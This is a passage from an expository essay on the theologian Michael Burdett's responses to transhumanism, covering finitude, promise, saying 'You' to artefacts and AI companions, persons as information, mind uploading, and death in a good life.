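Burdett and the transhumanists disagree first about whether the future can hold anything that the present does not produce. Transhumanists do expect novelty. In *Transhumanism, Truth and Equality*, the Norwegian theologian Alfsvåg (2015) quotes the claim that it may be impossible to predict what follows the Singularity. But an unpredictable event can still have ordinary causes, as the weather does. For Burdett, something "radically new" has to come from a source other than the present, and being unpredictable does not make the Singularity new in that sense. He also does not show that anything new in that sense has ever happened. His main example would be the resurrection of Jesus, and a reader who doubts it has no reason to expect a similar event.

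Burdett and the transhumanists also disagree about finitude. He regards limits as part of being a creature and part of what relates people to God, while they regard many of the same limits as faults to repair. Eppinette says that transhumanists hope to overcome "all finitude", but Bostrom claims less. According to Peters's summary at Patheos, Bostrom's posthuman condition includes a life expectancy of more than 500 years, which is still finite. Peters also cites the philosopher Benedikt Göcke, who points out that enhanced bodies could still be destroyed and that the universe will not support life for ever.

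If finitude is good, it is not obvious why Christians should hope for resurrection and eternal life. Burdett can answer that finitude means dependence on God and that the risen will still be dependent. In *Homo Novus*, the theologian Dürr later named this kind of answer *Vollendlichkeit*, an invented German word that joins the words for completion and finitude.

Secular writers also defend finitude. Prospect's *The curious religiosity of Martin Hägglund's secularism* discusses Hägglund, a Swedish philosopher who rejects the religious view that eternal life ranks above finite life. He thinks people care about things because they can lose them. His argument would help Burdett against the transhumanists, but Hägglund also uses it against the Christian hope.

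Other parts of the case also do not depend on God. A reader needs no theology to accept the history of technological dreaming, Heidegger's point that people are more than their present facts, or the contrast between promising and forecasting. Hannah Arendt, a former student of Heidegger's, argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that promises give people some security in an uncertain future, and that every birth brings someone into the world who can begin something new. Each birth is therefore a kind of arrival that does not require a miracle. But Arendt cannot offer a promise that covers the dead, or one that holds whatever human beings do, and for these Burdett needs a God with the power to keep his word.

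### What the reviewers made of it

Eppinette's main worry is about that power. In *Themelios*, he warns that some readers will be surprised, if not disappointed, that Burdett relies on Jüngel, who in Eppinette's opinion "presents a very weak view of God". Jüngel did think that Christians must learn who God is from the crucified Jesus, and he spoke of God as sharing in what perishes. Eppinette adds that Burdett acknowledges the problem, criticises Jüngel for it and tries to correct it. In Burdett's version, possibility and promise both rest on the power of the Trinity, and God keeps his promises, though often in unexpected ways.

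The correction is necessary, because a promise is only as reliable as its maker's ability to keep it. But the complaint seems to fit Kearney better than Jüngel. Kearney's God waits for human cooperation, whereas Jüngel's God decides what is possible at all and so is not obviously weak. By strengthening God's power, Burdett also makes the future less open than his talk of possibility suggests. He can keep both God's power and an open future only if the promise guarantees that God will be faithful without determining how God will do so.

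Willem Drees, a Dutch philosopher of religion, reviewed Burdett's book for *Zygon* in December 2017. He welcomed it as a correction to the habit of discussing science as a matter of knowledge and technology as a matter of ethics, since technology also changes how people understand themselves. He named Pattison as the book's main inspiration. He would add only gratitude, alongside hope and promise. This addition is useful because gratitude is a response to what people have already received, which a theology built on the future can easily neglect.

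Both reviews are short and friendly, and neither reviewer asks how a transhumanist would answer. The publisher's page for Burdett's book quotes Peter Manley Scott of Manchester, who called it "a deeply impressive achievement" in its scope in *Studies in Christian Ethics*. Pattison and the Oxford theologian Paul Fiddes also praise the book on that page, but publishers choose such endorsements to sell books, and Pattison had taught Burdett. Nottingham submitted the monograph to the 2021 national assessment of university research and asked that it count double, according to the book's record.

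### The essay on atheism and the Grove booklet

By then Burdett had tried out parts of the argument on general readers. In October 2013 the Marginalia Review of Books published his essay "Atheism 3.0: From New Atheism to Secular Transhumanism". He discussed the School of Life, founded by the writer Alain de Botton, and introduced transhumanism as a relative of secular humanism. In a passage quoted in Reformed Forum's *Atheism 3.0?*, he says that secular humanists and transhumanists both value reason, progress and the present life, but that transhumanists want to use biotechnology for more than healing. Reformed Forum's writer goes on to compare transhumanism to the Tower of Babel. Burdett is much less hostile in the quoted passage, and treats transhumanists as people with recognisable and partly admirable aims.

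The booklet *Technology and the Rise of Transhumanism* followed in 2014 from Grove Books, which publishes short guides for churches. Its last chapter is on eschatology, according to the contents list. Burdett begins with Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who in 1998 had a chip put in his arm that operated doors and lights. Warwick later used an implant connected to his nervous system to control a robotic arm in another country.

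The extracts in *Extending human ability through technology*, a post on the Anglican blog Psephizo, rely less on ideas of time than the monograph does and more on what a human being is. Burdett says humans are creatures who depend on God, and on food, water and air. They bear God's image, which Christians see most fully in Christ. Transhumanists, by contrast, offer only "the human writ large", with reason and will extended as if they were ends in themselves. He grants that both groups think people are becoming something better.

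He also emphasises sin, which he says no number of enhancements can deal with. One commenter on the post wondered whether the Church might some day produce an "anti-sin chip", and thought the result sounded like a Christian dystopia. Burdett's ideas suggest a reason to agree, because he describes redemption as a relation to Christ, and a chip might prevent bad actions but would not create that relation.

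## His later work on machines, information and death

After his first monograph, Burdett wrote less about the future and more about what a person is. In separate articles he has asked whether a person consists of information and whether people may relate to machines as they do to one another. He is unsure of his answer to the second question. He is also writing a book about the place of death in a good life. Transhumanists are still his main opponents.

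### Saying "You" to an artefact

In *Can we say 'you' to artifacts* (Burdett, 2016), a talk for a Faraday Institute course on robots and religion, he raised a question that he answered at length in a 2020 *Zygon* article. The article opens with the film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man going through a divorce falls in love with his computer's operating system. Viewers pity him at first, but the relationship seems to heal him, and Burdett asks whether such love is misplaced.

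Burdett takes his terms from the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber (1878–1965). In an I-It relation, someone treats a thing or another person as an object to study or use. In an I-You relation, someone addresses the other as a presence and gives it undivided attention. The same person or thing can be an It or a You, depending on how someone relates to it. A man who catalogues a woman's traits from a distance has made her an It, while Buber thought that even a tree could become a You. Other philosophers pressed him about the tree, and some suspected he believed that everything has a mind, but he never withdrew the claim. He also described meeting a Doric column in this way, as a form that had passed through a human mind and hand. Burdett isn't sure whether Buber found the maker present in such a work or only something the maker had meant.

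Heidegger and the French Catholic philosopher Gabriel Marcel (1889–1973) give Burdett reasons to want more of these relations. Heidegger wrote about a jug, a temple and a peasant's shoes to show that people can attend to made things without treating them as resources. Marcel valued what technology had done for medicine but feared that people would come to treat every question as a technical problem and see one another as sets of functions.

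Burdett's most direct support comes from Stephen Pattison, a British practical theologian. (The article's bibliography mistakenly lists his book under the name of George Pattison, Burdett's teacher.) In *Seeing Things* (2007), Stephen Pattison argues that people should have more person-like relations with the objects around them, and that they already have such relations more than they admit. People name their cars and call them cranky on cold mornings, and courts treat companies as legal persons. He borrows the anthropologist Alfred Gell's idea that a person extends beyond the skin into the things they make and use, which helps explain why believers feel a saint's presence in a relic. Burdett recalls seeing icons from Saint Catherine's Monastery on loan at the Getty Museum in Los Angeles, where visitors jostled to see objects that monks had used in worship and the faithful had kissed for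 centuries.

Burdett wants theologians to count bridges, cars and computers as part of God's creation, along with trees and lakes. He also thinks that speaking to artefacts as You would help people waste less and remember those who made the things they use. He gives no evidence that it would reduce waste, and many people are fond of cars that burn a lot of petrol. Treating objects like persons can also come at the expense of actual persons. Pattison himself observes that the *Mona Lisa* receives more respect and money than most African children do.

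That danger is greater with machines built to seem like people. Burdett relies on Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT who has studied sociable robots for decades. Children told her that a robot was "alive enough" to be a friend. At an exhibition on Darwin, her child looked at two live Galápagos tortoises and said the museum could have used a robot. Nursing home residents were suspicious of the robots she left with them, but within weeks they had named the robots, confided in them and asked to keep them. Many said they felt less lonely.

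Roboticists take such results as a reason to build more of these machines, especially for the sick and the lonely. Their strongest example is a resident whom nobody visits, who would be alone without the robot. Turkle replies that the robots offer a feeling of intimacy without the risks of a real relationship, because the user can always switch them off. She fears that people who get used to this will settle for less from one another.

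Burdett thinks people can say You to artefacts, already do, and should do so more, but not where it replaces relations with other people. He leaves open whether a machine could ever be a person in its own right. He is reluctant to rule it out because of Peter Singer's argument against speciesism, which holds that species membership is no ground for denying consideration to a being with equal capacities. He also follows Augustine in thinking that people flourish when they love each thing in the right way, which seems to require ranking things. But people have used such rankings to treat other people as beasts, and he worries that ranking a thing before meeting it already makes it an It.

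Andrew Proudfoot, who writes on theology and AI, responded to the article in a 2025 essay. He points out that Burdett's case for saying You to an artefact does not depend on whether it is conscious, and he asks what would change if it were. He thinks chatbots are not conscious, so the question is hypothetical. Buber had allowed for unequal relations, such as teaching, where the teacher must see the lesson from the pupil's side but the pupil cannot see it from the teacher's. Proudfoot thinks a conscious machine would at first be like the pupil, because people would have to introduce it to their world and would have a duty to help it rather than exploit it. Unlike a tree or a cat, it could hold a conversation, but it would share too little human experience to replace a human friend.

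His reading of Buber also eases Burdett's worry about ranking. Buber said that someone who meets a tree as You need not forget anything they know about its species or structure, so knowing what a machine is need not spoil the meeting. Proudfoot raises a harder problem by noting that an AI system does not simply express its designers' intentions the way a column expresses its sculptor's. Stephen Pattison held that objects get their person-like qualities from their makers and users. That works well for icons, but nobody wrote a chatbot's sentences, and it is hard to say whom its user would be meeting. Burdett's positive answer is therefore least secure for AI systems, the machines that prompted the question.

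Since 2020, researchers have begun to measure whether machines replace people. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users had such a friendship too. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness was a cause or a result of this use.

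An experiment at the University of British Columbia, described in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), comes closer to testing cause and effect. First-semester students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely. Those who messaged a chatbot became about 2% less lonely, no better than students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey of AI companion users in which 59% preferred talking with friends or family and 11% preferred the AI. These findings support Burdett's limit, since chatbots seem to be poor substitutes for people. They give less support to Turkle's fear that users will come to prefer chatbots, though two weeks is a short trial.

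Burdett returned to AI in a 2023 article on ethics. According to University of Nottingham's *Dr Michael Burdett's Outputs*, he argues there that Christian ethics needs one approach to proximate (more immediate) concerns about AI and another to ultimate concerns. It is unclear from that description whether he has published a view on catastrophic AI risk, and his articles on artefacts, information and enhancement contain none. He comes closest in a note to the 2020 article, where he writes that public worry about human-level AI distracts from more serious present problems with narrower systems in social media and law. He does not discuss there whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

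### Whether a person is information

In another *Zygon* article from 2023, Burdett and the theologian King-Ho Leung examine the ontology of information, the view that reality, including persons, fundamentally consists of information. They criticize the transhumanist version of this view as poor without rejecting the view itself, and they use the work of the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi to show that there is a better version.

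Floridi defines information as meaningful data that exist whether or not anyone is thinking of them. He calls the whole of reality, understood as information, the infosphere. By this he means the world people already live in, not a separate cyberspace. "We are our information", he writes, and a person's information belongs to them as their body does, not as their car does. On this account, taking someone's data is more like injuring them than robbing them. Floridi also thinks that everything has some worth simply because it exists, though other claims can override that worth, and a spider's life counts for less than a human's.

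Burdett and Leung find this close to the thought of Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), who followed Aristotle in holding that things consist of matter and form. Form makes matter into a certain kind of thing, as a shape makes bronze into a statue. For Aquinas, the soul is the form of the human body and makes it both human and a particular individual. He also taught that God gives creatures their goodness "through information". The Latin *informare* meant to give form, and Aquinas did not mean data, so the shared word is weak evidence of a similarity. The better parallel is that both men think something immaterial makes people who they are, and that the world has worth and meaning before anyone finds a use for it.

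Burdett and Leung think transhumanists overlook that second point, most clearly in their plans to upload minds. Uploading would mean mapping the connections in someone's brain, reproducing them in a computer, and regarding the result as the same person. If that worked, the original body would have been only a husk. Burdett and Leung compare the idea to two early Christian heresies. Docetists held that Christ only seemed to have a body, and gnostics believed that divine sparks lay trapped in matter, waiting for release. Transhumanists reject the supernatural, but according to Burdett and Leung they have made a new supernatural realm out of information, where they hope to escape decay. Floridi himself dismisses much of transhumanism as fanciful.

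Some of their evidence is weak. They describe a picture based on Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, with a robotic hand in place of the human one, as a common transhumanist image, but their source is the cover of *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, the collection by Christian theologians that contained Burdett's own 2011 chapter. They also quote David Pearce, a co-founder of the organisation Humanity+, who wants people to engineer paradise and become "god-like". Pearce's language is religious, but he proposes to do this by rewriting the genetic code, which would change bodies rather than abandon them.

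A transhumanist can reply that uploading is close to the opposite of gnosticism. Gnostics thought spirit was a different kind of thing from matter, whereas most believers in uploading think spirit doesn't exist and a mind is something a physical system does. An uploaded mind would still need hardware and electricity, and it could have a robotic body. Living bodies also replace much of their material over time, and nobody thinks the person has died, so what survives seems to be the pattern. Christians need some similar account of continuity if they expect God to raise people whose bodies decayed long ago.

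This is a good answer to the charge of gnosticism, but it does not show that the upload would be the same person. A computer could run two copies at once, and they could not both be the one person who entered the scanner. The gradual replacement of matter in a living body does not produce a second copy. Aquinas would object for a different reason, because he thought a human soul was the form of a human body, and a computer is not a human body. Either objection would be more persuasive to a secular reader than the comparison with heresies, which mainly gives Christians reasons to be suspicious.

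The charge does not fit transhumanists who do not want to be uploaded. Burdett and Leung say these people also hold some ontology of information, because they want to merge with their technology. In support, they discuss a 1998 paper in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that his notebook serves as his memory and so counts as part of his mind. But someone could accept this, or feel that an implant had become part of them, without believing that they consist of information or that their body is disposable.

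Burdett had already described a clear counterexample in *Creatures bound for glory* (Burdett and Lorrimar, 2019), which discusses Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who studies the biology of ageing in the hope of reversing it. De Grey is unlikely to think of the body as a husk, since he has devoted his career to repairing it. A milder complaint may still apply to him, that he treats the body as material to engineer and ignores any purpose it already has. To support that complaint, Burdett and Leung would have to explain how his aims differ from those of ordinary medicine.

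### Whether a good life needs death

The 2019 article is mainly about what humans need to flourish. Burdett and Victoria Lorrimar, a theologian then working in Australia, judge each view of enhancement by how well it combines creaturehood (dependence on God and on other creatures) with deification (sharing in God's life). They think Christians need both and that most participants in the debate have kept only one.

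Burdett and Lorrimar argue that transhumanists want something like deification, but without God, and regard the present human condition as too poor to flourish in. They contrast them with secular humanists such as Leon Kass, the physician and ethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council. Kass thinks finitude makes the best things in life possible, including seriousness, virtue and the love of beauty. Burdett and Lorrimar reply that secular humanists struggle to explain why being natural is enough to make something good. They feel closer to critical posthumanists such as Donna Haraway, who stresses how much humans depend on animals and machines, but they find no final purpose in her view.

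Theologians divide in a similar way. Philip Hefner calls humans co-creators with God and is willing to see transhumanism as contributing to that work, while Brent Waters thinks birth and mortality are marks of creaturehood that people should keep. Burdett and Lorrimar describe humans as "creatures bound for glory". In their account, God completes what people already are, so becoming more like God does not make them any less creatures. Technology may improve the futurum, but glory belongs to the adventus and only God can give it, so they neither forbid enhancement nor require it.

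This settles few practical questions. Waters would probably have doubts about a drug that added fifty healthy years, and Hefner might welcome it, but Burdett and Lorrimar would refer it to further ethical deliberation. They say that Christians can defend "certain creaturely limits" but do not specify which. Burdett has since approached human control over biology through the doctrine of providence, God's guidance of the world towards his purposes. In *Purpose and Providence in Evolutionary Perspective*, Burdett and Jackson (2025) argue that evolution and genetic engineering help to show that providence is complex and difficult to achieve.

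Death is the most important limit in this debate, and it is the subject of Burdett's planned book, *Death and Glory: Humanism, Transhumanism and Christianity*. In *Death and Glory in Techno-scientific Societies*, a short statement of the project, he argues that no vision of eternal life deserves to be called glorified unless it takes full account of death. He thinks some virtues appear only when people face death, or the suffering and disability that come with it.

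On his University of Nottingham page, Burdett uses Tolstoy's story *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* as his example. Ivan, a successful judge, learns to pity his wife and to love others only in his last days, when he stops denying that he is dying. Burdett adds that caring for a dying relative can have a similar effect on the carer. Gerasim, the young servant who cheerfully nurses Ivan, is an even better example for Burdett's point. Gerasim is healthy, but he knows that he too will die one day and does not grudge the trouble.

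The case for life extension begins with how much people lose by dying. Bostrom, as Burdett and Lorrimar report, thinks hundreds or even thousands of extra years would be good if people stayed healthy. Survey respondents show little enthusiasm for longer lives, but he suspects they imagine extra years of frailty. A supporter could add that Ivan was only forty-five. He needed to stop pretending that he would never die, but then he could have benefited from another forty years with the wife he had just learned to pity. Nobody withholds antibiotics so that a patient's family can learn compassion. People who lived for centuries would still have accidents and lose friends, so they would have enough chances to learn it.

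Burdett can accept most of this, because he objects to the denial of death and does not say that people should die sooner. But then his thesis counts only against a certain attitude to longer life and gives no reason to refuse longer life itself. It applies most strongly to someone like Kurzweil, who takes hundreds of pills a day in the hope of living for ever. Burdett cannot simply adopt Kass's defence of finitude either, since he also hopes for eternal life. He needs to show that people can keep after death what they learned by facing it. The risen Christ in the Gospel of John, whose body still bears its wounds, gives him one image of this.

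He may develop such an answer in the book, which does not seem to have appeared. On his staff page he still says he is writing it, and gives a tentative title. It is also missing from the university's list of his outputs, which includes work from 2025, but that is weaker evidence because the list omits a related chapter he has published. That chapter, *Death and Glory in a Technological World* (Burdett, 2023), is in the collection *Human Flourishing in a Technological World*, whose contributors also write about healthcare, disability and ageing.
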